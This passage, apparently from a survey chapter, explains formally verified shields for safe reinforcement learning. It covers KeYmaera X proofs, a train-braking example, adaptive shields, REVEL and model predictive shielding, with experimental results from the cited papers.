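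For a hybrid program $\alpha$, the formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after every possible run of $\alpha$. The expert has to prove

$$\text{Init} \to [(\text{Ctrl}; \text{Plant})^*]\,\text{Safe}.$$

Here Ctrl is the controller, Plant is the physics, and Init and Safe are conditions on the state. The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, it will satisfy Safe after any number of control decisions, each followed by physical motion. A run can end at any point during the motion, so Safe must also hold between decisions.

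To prove a claim about any number of repetitions, the expert needs a loop invariant, which is a formula Inv that describes the invariant set $K$ from the safety argument. Init must imply Inv, Inv must imply Safe, and every round of Ctrl and Plant must preserve Inv. This proof covers every action that Ctrl permits, whereas the safety argument required only the fallback policy to stay inside $K$.

The usual tool is KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover in which the user guides the proof and the software checks each step. Mitsch and Platzer (2017) explain in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* that it needs a user because no algorithm can confirm every true safety claim about hybrid systems. They add that human insight is needed most for finding invariants, and that even the arithmetic left at the end of a proof, which a computer can settle in principle, may take too long in practice.

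### A train that must stop in time

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the method with a train that must not pass a point $e$, the end of the track that the network has assigned to it. The train has position $x$ and speed $v$. It can accelerate at rate $A$ or brake at rate $B$, and at most $T$ seconds pass between decisions. The model is

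$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Init} &\equiv A, B, T > 0 \;\land\; x + \tfrac{v^2}{2B} \le e \\
\text{Ctrl} &\equiv (a := -B) \;\cup\; \Big(?\big(x + vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e\big);\; a := A\Big) \\
\text{Plant} &\equiv \{x' = v,\; v' = a \;\&\; v \ge 0\} \ \text{ for at most } T \text{ seconds} \\
\text{Safe} &\equiv x \le e.
\end{aligned}
$$

The controller can always brake, but it can accelerate only if the train could do so for $T$ seconds and still stop in time. The distance covered while accelerating is $vT + AT^2/2$, and the stopping distance from the new speed is $(v+AT)^2/2B$.

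The loop invariant is $x + v^2/2B \le e$, which means the train would stop at or before $e$ if it braked now. The invariant implies Safe because the stopping distance is never negative.

Braking and accelerating both preserve this condition. While the train brakes, its predicted stopping point $x + v^2/2B$ stays fixed because it changes at the rate $v + v(-B)/B = 0$. While the train accelerates, the stopping point moves forward, so it is furthest forward after the full $T$ seconds, which is the case the controller's test checks.

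Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, with $T = 1$ s, $A = 1$ m/s² and $B = 2$ m/s². It needs $20^2/4 = 100$ m to stop if it brakes immediately, and $20 + 0.5 + 21^2/4 = 130.75$ m if it accelerates for one second before braking.

| Distance to $e$ | What the shield permits |
|---|---|
| 130.75 m or more | Braking or accelerating |
| From 100 m to just under 130.75 m | Only braking |
| Less than 100 m | Only braking, which no longer prevents an overrun |

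In the first row, a learning agent can choose freely, for example to save energy or keep to the timetable. In the second row, the shield replaces any attempt to accelerate with braking. The last row lies outside the invariant set, so a train that starts there has no safety guarantee.

The initial safe policy here is to brake, and the expert supplied it. The expert wrote braking into the controller as an action that needs no test, and chose an invariant which states that braking will still work. The theorem prover only checked this idea. Feng and colleagues point out that software could in principle compute a fallback action from the proved controller, but the existing tools require the user to name one so that the shield runs quickly. This adds little work, since the expert must already prove that a permitted action always exists.

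The proof shows that the permitted actions are safe, but some forbidden actions may be safe too. It therefore does not guarantee minimum interference, unlike the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues. The train's invariant is as large as possible, because outside it even full braking would not stop the train in time, but the controller still forbids some safe actions. At 120 m, the train could keep its speed for one second, cover 20 m and still have the 100 m it needs to stop. The controller has no action for keeping speed, so the train must brake. An expert could permit a range of accelerations instead of two, but the proof would be more complicated.

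### Justified speculative control

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) began this approach to shielding by introducing justified speculative control. The method uses a tool called ModelPlex to derive two monitors from the proved formula, along with a proof that they are correct. The controller monitor accepts a proposed action if Ctrl permits it. For the train, it evaluates the test for acceleration. After the action, the model monitor checks whether the observed result fits Plant. For example, if a car has accelerated at rate $A$ for $t$ seconds, its speed must have risen by $At$.

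At each step, the model monitor first checks whether the previous transition fits the model. If it does, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, the agent may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer consider this speculation justified because the proof no longer applies once the environment has departed from the model. An action such as braking may still be sensible then, but their basic algorithm does not favour it.

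Their main theorem is that if the model is accurate, the agent visits only safe states during learning, whichever learning algorithm it uses. The guarantee also covers the learned policy, provided the designer supplies a fallback policy known to be safe.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it or losing it. The follower may always widen the gap, but it may close the gap only if it could still avoid a collision afterwards. This is the same kind of test as for the train. They trained agents with Q-learning and ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states.

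| Training | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded, 1,000 steps | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| Shielded, 100,000 steps | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unshielded, 1,000 steps | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Unshielded, 100,000 steps | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The shielded agent never crashed, and it followed the leading car steadily from more starting states than the unshielded agent did. But even after 100,000 steps, it lost the leading car from 96% of starting states. Always widening the gap is safe, so the proof gave the agent a safe way to act but little help with the task. The result also reflects a very simple learning algorithm, and Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary.

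In a second test, the simulator occasionally shifted the cars' relative position in a way the model did not allow. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case, but the learned policies crashed from only three to seven starting states.

Justified speculative control assumes that the shield knows the exact state. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) relaxed this assumption for agents that learn from images. Hunt and colleagues trained an object detector to locate obstacles, assumed a limit on its error, and added that limit to the safety formula as a margin. The detector had to recognise only objects that mattered for safety, because the agent still used the whole image to earn reward. Shielded agents visited no unsafe states in four simulated environments. The designer still had to supply the initial safe policy. Hunt and colleagues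 list this controller among their assumptions and give the example of a model that brakes when it is too close to a hazard.

Engineers also apply this kind of model to hand-written software. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models a waypoint-following self-driving vehicle as a repeated sequence of control and physics, and combines proofs in KeYmaera X with runtime monitoring.

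### Shields that adapt to what the agent learns

A fixed proof must cover the worst case. If the expert knows only that a train's brakes work at between half and full strength, the shield must always assume half. Feng and colleagues therefore developed adaptive shields, which permit more actions as the agent measures its environment. The expert writes unknown quantities as symbols, and the controller uses bounds on them. The proof holds for every value of the bounds, so the shield can tighten them during operation without a new proof.

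In one example, the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the acceleration the controller commands and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline\theta$ and $\varphi$ is at most $\bar\varphi$, full braking ($u = -B$) slows the train at a rate of at least $\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$. Suppose $B = 2$ m/s² and the initial bounds are $\underline\theta = 0.5$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.2$ m/s². The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.8 m/s², so the shield must reserve 250 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements tighten the bounds to $\underline\theta = 0.9$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.05$ m/s², the guaranteed rate rises to 1.75 m/s² and the reserve falls to about 114 m.

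Feng and colleagues require the expert to prove that tighter bounds can never shrink the invariant set. Otherwise, an agent that correctly tightened a bound could end up outside the set, with no action that the proof covers. In the braking example, the requirement holds because tighter bounds can only raise the guaranteed braking rate. The expert must also prove that the invariant implies safety, that the controller and physics preserve the invariant, that at least one action is always available, and that each rule for updating a bound is sound.

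The unknown can also be a function. On a track with unknown slopes, gravity adds an acceleration $f(x)$ that depends on the position. The expert assumes that $f$ never exceeds $F$ and changes by at most $k$ per metre. Using only the limit $F$, the train needs a distance of $v^2/(2(B-F))$ to stop. With values from one of the case studies, $B = 4$ m/s², $F = 3$ m/s², $k = 0.0025$ per s² and a speed of 30 m/s, this is 450 m.

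Suppose $f$ is known to be at most zero at the train's current position. Within the next 450 m, $f$ can rise to at most $0.0025 \times 450 = 1.125$ m/s². The brakes therefore slow the train by at least 2.875 m/s², and it stops within about 157 m. Repeating the argument with 157 m in place of 450 m would reduce the distance to about 125 m, but the invariant of Feng and colleagues uses the argument only once. The shield is therefore safe but somewhat more cautious than the available information requires.

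### Learning the bounds from noisy measurements

A noisy measurement can make a slope look gentler than it is, so the shield can rely on it only with some probability. Suppose the agent has measured $f$ at position $x_i$ and obtained the value $\omega_i$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

$$f(x) \le \omega_i + k|x - x_i| + \sigma z_\varepsilon.$$

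The second term accounts for possible changes in slope between the two positions. The third accounts for noise, where $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging $n$ measurements with equal weights divides the noise term by $\sqrt n$, but also includes measurements from further away.

The best compromise depends on the track and the sensor. Feng and colleagues tested two combinations, limiting the probability of failure in each episode to $10^{-7}$. If the agent uses this entire allowance on one update, $z_\varepsilon$ is about 5.2. On an irregular track with an accurate sensor ($k = 0.002$, $\sigma = 0.001$), the noise term is only 0.005 m/s², but a measurement from 100 m away adds 0.2, so the agent should use recent measurements. On a smooth track with a poor sensor ($k = 0.00001$, $\sigma = 1$), a single measurement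 is useless because its noise term is 5.2 and the expert already knows that $f$ is at most 2.5. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the noise term to 0.52, and even a measurement from a kilometre away adds only 0.01.

The expert can leave this choice to the agent. The expert writes update rules that are sound however the agent weights the measurements, and the agent learns when to combine them and how large an $\varepsilon$ to use. Each update takes its $\varepsilon$ from a total safety budget. When the budget runs out, the agent can no longer tighten the bounds, but it can keep acting within the existing ones. By the main theorem, the system stays safe with probability at least one minus the budget, provided the environment satisfies the model's assumptions.

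The budget resembles the safety level of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, but the agent here uses it up by relying on bounds that may be false, whereas theirs takes actions that may fail. As long as all the bounds are true, every permitted action is safe.

An agent that manages its own measurements could measure the same slope many times and keep only the most favourable result, which would make the calculated probability wrong. The agent therefore has to choose its weights and $\varepsilon$ without seeing the measured values. It also cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because the first use may have influenced where the agent went next.

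### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed shields, which never use the measurements to update the permitted actions, and with no shield. For a fair comparison, they also gave the inferred bounds as information to the agents with a fixed shield or no shield.

In the first case study, a train repeatedly climbs the same hill. In the second, a train meets a new track in every episode and has to learn how to use its budget. In the third, a robot must cross a river at night by a bridge whose location it doesn't know. It can locate the bridge only when it is nearby with its lamp on. In the fourth, an aircraft has to avoid another that may not be following the same collision-avoidance rules.

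| Case study | Training crashes without a shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| New tracks, irregular, accurate sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| New tracks, smooth, poor sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| River crossing | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

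The figures are averages over three training runs, and the rewards come from tests after training. Neither type of shielded agent crashed in any of these runs. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed shield lost, and in the last two case studies agents with the adaptive shield did about as well as unshielded agents. It added at most 15% to the training time.

The river shows most clearly why adaptation can be necessary. The fixed shield never incorporated the bridge's location, so it never let the robot cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, turn on its lamp, walk along the bank until it detected the bridge, and then cross. The initial safe policy was to stay out of the river, which was useless for the task but gave the robot time to look for the bridge.

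The shield checks that the aircraft can still pass above the highest altitude the intruder could reach, or below the lowest. If the intruder follows the rules, the range of altitudes is smaller and a gentler manoeuvre is enough. Each of two independent signs of compliance is wrong with probability $10^{-4}$. One sign is too weak for an allowed risk of $10^{-7}$, but both are wrong at once with probability $10^{-8}$, so the aircraft can rely on the two together.

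The reward also depends on which statistical inequality the expert uses. For the train on one hill, Feng and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the bounds. When they replaced it with Chebyshev's, which is also valid but looser here, the reward fell from 7.0 to 5.4, about the same as with the fixed shield.

A large safety budget can remove the protection. On the smooth track, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes during training, more than with no shield. With budgets of $10^{-5}$ or less, there were no crashes. The budget also applies to each episode separately, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, a budget of $10^{-7}$ guarantees only that this chance is at most one in a thousand.

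### The need for an expert

One drawback is that few people can do this work, since the expert has to understand the physics, write it in a specialised logic, find an invariant and guide a theorem prover. Feng and colleagues agree that this is "a nontrivial skill to acquire", but argue that a small amount of human insight makes the method far more general than automatic ones. Reachability analysis, which computes the states a system could reach, usually gives guarantees only for a limited time when it runs during operation. Model checking against LTL formulas covers unlimited time, but it needs a finite model and scales poorly with the number of variables. Methods based on Gaussian processes, a statistical model of unknown functions, can adapt to data, but their guarantees depend on assumptions that are very hard to test. Feng and colleagues know of no earlier method that could handle their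 examples with unknown slopes or an unknown intruder.

The case studies produced 32 statements to prove. The prover, KeYmaera X, proved 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. These figures support the claim that the proofs are manageable, but they exclude the time needed to find the controller and the invariant. The systems were also small, and the people who modeled them were experts in the logic.

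Harder systems can take much longer. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, mention a nuclear power plant's cooling system whose proof took a human expert three days. They describe expert proving as a bottleneck for the whole approach and try to remove it with the language model GPT-5. GPT-5 proposes a proof and KeYmaera X checks it. If the check fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. GPT-5's errors cannot produce a false theorem, because KeYmaera X accepts only valid steps.

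This system proved all five of their difficult case studies, while the existing automation in KeYmaera X proved none. It found a proof for the cooling system in less than 50 minutes, for about seven dollars. In another case study, on keeping predator and prey populations above a minimum, it also found the loop invariant, the kind of step that Mitsch and Platzer had thought most needed human insight.

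These results weaken the objection, because the rare skill of proving theorems may no longer be essential. Someone still has to describe the physics and the safety condition correctly, and for the cooling system, a human also specified when the coolant should flow. Tools such as CESAR are meant to compute the permitted actions too.

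## Starting from a simple controller built by hand

A shield needs only one fallback policy with an invariant set, so an expert does not have to prove a whole family of controllers safe. Anderson and colleagues therefore ask the designer to build a single simple controller by hand and verify it. This controller may be slow or even useless for the task, because good performance will come from learning.

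Simple controllers are much easier to verify than neural networks. A linear controller multiplies each measured quantity by a fixed number and adds the results, so a verifier can calculate how it transforms a whole range of states at once. A network has many more adjustable weights, and every learning step changes them. Anderson and colleagues tried the best tools of 2020 on the networks from their experiments. The tools could not verify any of them within half an hour, so verifying a network again after each update was infeasible.

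*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) also uses a fallback to provide the guarantee and a learned policy to provide the performance. It calls the fallback's origin "immaterial", so a standard industrial controller or an engineer's rule of thumb will do, as long as it has the required formal property. In that paper, the property is reaching a goal rather than avoiding unsafe states.

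### Adding a neural network to a verified controller

The system of Anderson and colleagues is called REVEL, short for "reinforcement learning with verified exploration". One of its inputs is a fallback policy $g_0$ that the designer has constructed by hand. Another is an inductive invariant $\varphi_0$, which proves that $g_0$ is safe under the worst-case model $P^\#$. Every policy that REVEL runs then has the form

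$$h(s) = \textbf{if } P^\#(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi \textbf{ then } f(s) \textbf{ else } g(s),$$

where $f$ is a neural network, $g$ is the current fallback and $\varphi$ is its invariant. This is the shield from the safety argument, with $\varphi$ as the invariant set $K$. The shield looks only at the one action that the network has proposed in the current state, so nobody has to prove anything about the network as a whole, even as training changes it.

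REVEL repeats three steps. The first, called lifting, trains a network to imitate the current fallback, so learning starts from cautious behaviour. An inaccurate copy does no harm, because the shield still checks its actions. In the update step, ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network while $g$ and $\varphi$ stay fixed. The projection step searches for a new fallback, with a new invariant, that behaves as much like the trained network as possible while being simple enough to verify.

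The projection step is the difficult one. REVEL's fallbacks are piecewise linear, meaning that flat boundaries divide the states into regions, each with its own linear rule. The algorithm cuts a region in two and fits a new rule to the network's behaviour in each half. To keep a rule safe while changing it, the algorithm draws a box around the rule's current coefficients and trims the box until the verifier can prove that every rule inside it is safe. It then moves the rule one step towards the network's behaviour, brings it back inside the box if the step went outside, and draws a new box. The verifier therefore has to check only policies close to the search path.

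REVEL does these proofs with abstract interpretation, a standard technique for verifying programs. The verifier keeps an interval for each state variable, wide enough to contain every value the variable could have. It passes the intervals through the controller and the worst-case model step by step, and checks whether they overlap the unsafe states. The intervals may include states the system can never reach, so the verifier sometimes rejects a safe controller, but it never accepts one unsafe under the model. The verifier also produces the invariant, which the experts in the previous section usually had to find by insight.

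An invented example shows how the fallback limits the learner. A car must keep its speed $v$ between $-1$ and $1$. At each step the controller changes the speed by $a$, and a disturbance adds up to $0.1$ in either direction. The hand-built fallback halves the speed, so $a = -v/2$. Starting from rest, the speed under this fallback can reach $0.1$, then $0.15$, then $0.175$, but never more than $0.2$. A verifier that works forwards from the start state, as REVEL's does, therefore finds the invariant $-0.2 \le v \le 0.2$, and the shield keeps the learner to a fifth of the speed limit or less.

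Suppose the network learns that driving faster earns more reward. The projection step might then replace the fallback with $a = (0.7 - v)/2$, which moves the speed towards $0.7$. From rest, the new fallback keeps the speed between $0$ and $0.9$, so the learner can now drive at up to nine tenths of the limit.

The original fallback could have allowed the learner almost as much. Halving any speed between $-1$ and $1$ leads to a speed between $-0.6$ and $0.6$, so the whole legal range is also an invariant set for this fallback. With this set, the shield would let the learner aim for any speed up to $0.9$. The size of the set that the designer can prove invariant therefore matters more than how well the fallback performs the task.

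### How much a poor starting shield costs

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control problems. In "mountain car", an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill without going over the crest behind it. In the road problems, a car must reach a position without exceeding a speed limit, and in the obstacle problems, a robot must go around a forbidden area. The others include a pendulum with a limit on its angular velocity and a car that follows another.

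The experiments compared REVEL with three alternatives. The first was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard learning algorithm, with a penalty for each safety violation. The second was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep a separate safety cost below a limit. The third was REVEL with its projection step switched off, so the learner kept the designer's shield throughout. The table gives the average number of violations per run for the two unshielded algorithms, and the share of REVEL's training time spent computing new shields.

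| Problem | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL's time spent on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 74% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93% |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 97% |
| Obstacle to the side | 12.4 | 1.0 | 87% |
| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 118.6 | 83% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8% |
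| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 79% |

Each unshielded algorithm violated the safety requirement on eight of the ten problems. REVEL's guarantee did not reduce performance much. REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on seven problems, and it did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two.

REVEL outperformed the fixed shield on four of the ten problems, and by a wide margin on the noisy road and mountain car. On the other six, improving the shield brought no clear advantage, so the designer's first attempt was already good enough. Even on those problems, the fixed shield could make the agent's behaviour awkward. When avoiding an obstacle, the agent with the fixed shield turned sharply where the shield intervened, while REVEL's agent followed a smooth path. In cruise control, the agent with the fixed shield was the first to slow down behind the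 leading car. REVEL's agent closed the gap faster and braked later, without crashing.

These results suggest that a crude starting shield is often harmless and that learning can repair it in at least some of the cases where it isn't. They do not show that any safe controller would work as a starting point, because both versions of REVEL began with the same hand-built fallback on each problem. Testing this directly would require varying the quality of that fallback, which nobody did.

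The theory gives a reason to expect trouble from a very restrictive start. Anderson and colleagues bound the average amount by which REVEL's fallbacks fall short of the best one, after $T$ rounds, by a quantity of the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta + L\zeta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the projection step, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ measure the noise and bias in the learning signal, and $L$ is a constant describing how smoothly the cost varies between policies. The important term is $\zeta$, an upper limit on the probability that the fallback steps in. More rounds of training alone do not shrink it. When the fallback acts, the action does not depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from the outcome. A shield that rejects almost everything therefore leaves the learner little to learn from and the projection step little to imitate. The theorem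 relies on simplifying assumptions, including a convex cost, so it helps explain what goes wrong but does not predict the size of the effect.

Repairing a poor start is also slow. On the eight problems other than the pendulum and cruise control, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time on shields, although it computed only five new ones per run. For the noisy road in two dimensions, the shields took about seven hours, while the network updates took 16 minutes. The pendulum and cruise control have simpler safety properties, and their shields took less than two minutes.

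The experiments used a weaker guarantee than the safety argument provides. For each problem, Anderson and colleagues proved that the policy could not violate the requirement within a fixed number of steps from any state in $\varphi$. Training episodes lasted at most 100 or 200 steps, so a limited guarantee can be enough if it covers the whole episode, but a machine that runs continuously needs a full invariant.

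Besides building ten simple controllers, Anderson and colleagues had to construct a worst-case model of each environment by hand from its physics. The verifier can handle only piecewise linear models, so where the physics contained a sine or cosine, they enclosed the curve between straight lines above and below. The fallback controller can be crude, but a user who gets the model or the specification wrong will have false confidence in the result. REVEL revises its initial controller but never this model, which Anderson and colleagues name as a limitation. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues instead tighten the model during operation and keep the expert's controller.

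### Proving safety only near a resting point

REVEL verifies its fallback for every state in the invariant before the learner acts. The computation needed for such proofs can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Working in unfamiliar places adds more variables, because the positions of the obstacles become part of the robot's state. Model predictive shielding avoids this problem because its simulations test only the states that the robot is about to enter.

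This test reduces what the designer has to prove. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* builds the fallback from two parts. The first holds the robot at a safe equilibrium point, a state in which it can remain at rest, such as standing upright for a walking robot or hovering for a quadcopter. This part alone would be useless as a fallback because its invariant set would contain only resting points, so the shield would never let the robot move.

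The second part is a recovery policy, which tries to bring a moving robot to rest. A state is recoverable if the recovery policy leads from it to a resting point within $N$ steps without passing through an unsafe state. The recovery policy needs no proof of its own because the shield simulates it each time before using it. It can be as simple as braking hard, or a neural network trained for the purpose. A bad recovery policy fails more simulations, which makes the shield stricter but not less safe. If a simulation takes too long, the shield can count it as a failure.

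A running robot can therefore follow its learned policy for as long as the recovery policy could still stop it. If the robot gets close to that limit, the recovery policy slows it down until the learned policy can safely take over again, which does not require a complete stop.

Some resting points are unstable. A pole balanced on a cart falls over after the slightest push, so the controller has to correct its position continually. The usual solution is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Near the resting point, the designer approximates the dynamics by a linear equation $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, where $x$ is the deviation from rest and $u$ is the control input. The LQR is the controller that minimizes the sum over time of

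$$x^\top Q x + u^\top R u,$$

which penalizes both deviation and effort, with weights $Q$ and $R$ that the designer chooses. The best controller is itself linear, and software finds it quickly. The linear approximation is accurate only near the resting point, so the designer must also calculate a region around that point in which the controller keeps the real, nonlinear system safe.

The original method does this calculation for polynomial dynamics. Other dynamics have to be approximated by polynomials, which removes the theoretical guarantee, although the paper maintains that the approximations are accurate enough for safety in practice. The method also assumes that the shield has an exact model of the dynamics and that there are no disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses the same kind of fallback for systems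 with random disturbances.

### Recovering under unknown dynamics

A shield that simulates the future needs a model of the environment, but a reinforcement learning agent usually starts without one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) let the agent learn the model while the shield is using it. They argue that robust model predictive shielding relies on heuristics that break its safety guarantee, and they aim for a guarantee that holds despite both disturbances and an unknown environment.

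The fallback is an LQR with an invariant set $K$ around a resting point. For each state variable, the agent learns a Gaussian process, which predicts how the variable will change and how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty is small near states that the agent has already visited and large elsewhere. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts the next state and then the $N$ states that would follow under the fallback. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_t$. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the set of safe states and the last one also lies within $K$. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

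The learner can therefore leave $K$ as long as the fallback could very probably bring it back. The learner also practises inside the learned model, where unsafe actions do no damage, so it needs the shield only for actions in the real environment.

Goodall and Belardinelli's main theorem bounds the risk of the whole run by a total budget $\varepsilon$. The per-step values $\varepsilon_t$ divide up this budget, as they do in *RECREG*, a later paper by the same researchers, so long runs need very small values. With $\varepsilon_t = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, the total risk can be as high as 0.1.

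Small values of $\varepsilon_t$ are the reason for using ellipsoids. An earlier method, statistical model predictive shielding, simulates many random futures and allows the action if they all turn out well. To establish a risk of at most $\varepsilon_t$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it needs about

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log(1/(1-\varepsilon_t))}$$

simulations. For $\varepsilon_t = 10^{-4}$ and 99% confidence, that is about 46,000 for every check. The ellipsoids take the same time to compute however small the risk. In a timing test that looked 100 steps ahead, they took 6.5 seconds, while only 5,000 simulated futures took 116 seconds.

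Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with model predictive shielding and its extension in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave these two methods the exact dynamics, without disturbances or noise. They also tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian (another algorithm that penalizes safety costs), both without prior knowledge. The table shows the average reward at the end of training for five of the ten tasks, with the probability of a safe episode in brackets where it was below 1.

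| Task | Learned model, shielded | Predictive shielding | Dynamic predictive shielding | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cart without dropping its pole | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.98) | 171.0 (0.81) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.88) |
| Obstacle in the way | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.94) | 34.2 (0.00) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.97) | 22.9 (0.00) |
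| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

All three shielded methods were safe in every task at the end of training. The new shield earned the highest reward among the perfectly safe methods in seven of the ten tasks, counting ties, even though two of the methods it was compared with were given the dynamics. The fallback most clearly reduced reward in the moving-cart task, where the shielded agents earned less than half as much as the unshielded ones. The learner had to keep the cart moving, but the fallback tried to hold it still with the pole upright.

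The shielded agent did violate the safety requirement early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated. The theorem allows for this, because it assumes that the model's error bounds are correct. The fallback was safe throughout, but the shield relied on an inaccurate model and switched to the fallback too late. An agent could follow only the fallback until the model was accurate, but it would then gather data only around the resting point, leaving the model uncertain everywhere else.

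The theorem also assumes that the predicted states follow a bell-shaped distribution closely enough for the ellipsoids to be accurate. When Goodall and Belardinelli tested this assumption, the predicted states for the cart usually passed, but those for the first obstacle task failed at 13 of 21 time steps. The deviations were small, and a test with 5,000 samples detects even slight ones. But small deviations matter most at the extremes of the distribution, and a guarantee against events with a probability of one in ten thousand depends on those extremes.

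### Which model the fallback came from

The agent needs the LQR and its invariant set before learning starts, and Goodall and Belardinelli assume "privileged access" to both. A designer computes an LQR from the matrices $A$ and $B$, which describe the dynamics near the resting point, and an invariant set from a model of how the system moves and how strongly disturbances can push it. If the dynamics are unknown, it is unclear how the designer would compute either one.

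The appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* shows that in the experiments the fallback controller and its invariant set came from the true dynamics, which were not available to the learner. For the cart and mountain car, Goodall and Belardinelli linearized the environment's own equations, computed the LQR from the result, and used a software toolbox to calculate the invariant set, accounting for the known limits on the disturbances.

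This matters less in the road and obstacle tasks, where the fallback slows the vehicle down and the invariant set follows from the fact that braking works. A designer could know that braking works on a real vehicle without knowing its equations of motion.

The hopping robot is the hardest case. It has 11 state variables and makes contact with the ground, and Goodall and Belardinelli linearized its simulator numerically. To estimate the invariant set, they repeatedly doubled the size parameter of an ellipsoid around the resting point, running 256 simulations for each candidate, until the controller failed to stay inside. This test provides evidence that the set is invariant but doesn't prove it. Even if all 256 simulations succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, far above the $10^{-4}$ that the shield allowed per step.

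The resulting set was so small that the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable and intervened constantly. The robot earned 1,000 points by staying upright for 1,000 steps, but it did not hop. Its learned policy hardly ever acted, so the perfect safety record came from the fallback. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method's practical value depends critically on the quality of the fallback and the size of its invariant set. They add that finding large enough sets for complex robots is an open problem.

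The assumption is still weaker than full knowledge of the dynamics. Engineers often have a good model of a machine near its normal resting point, but a poor one of how it behaves at high speed or on rough ground. Recovery-based shielding could use the good model to learn how the machine behaves in those harder conditions. The experiments do not test this, because the fallback came from an exact model. A more convincing test would compute the fallback and its invariant set from a model with plausible errors and check whether the guarantee holds on the real system.

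Goodall and Belardinelli suggest computing the fallback during operation instead of preparing it in advance. *RECREG* partly achieves this by training its own fallback, and it has three modes. In the first, the designer supplies the exact transition probabilities. In the second, the agent estimates them from data, and in the third, it estimates the risk of each action directly. Only the first mode guarantees safety from the start of training, so doing without a hand-built fallback requires either complete knowledge of the model or accepting some risk early on. Other researchers learn the fallback from earlier data, as the next section describes.

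### Changing a policy that is already safe

Sometimes the designer already has a safe neural network, because an agent has learned one task and now has to learn another. Ordinary training on the new task can destroy the safe behaviour. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates in advance how far each of the network's weights can move before the network becomes unsafe on the old task. The calculation resembles REVEL's projection step, which also proves a box of policies safe, but here the box contains the network's own weights.

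The designer supplies a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method uses this function to list every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there. The network assigns a probability to each action, and in use the agent always takes the most probable one. If a state has $m$ safe actions and their combined probability is more than $m/(m+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(m+1)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. The agent therefore always chooses a safe action in that state. With two safe actions, for example, their combined probability must exceed two thirds to guarantee this.

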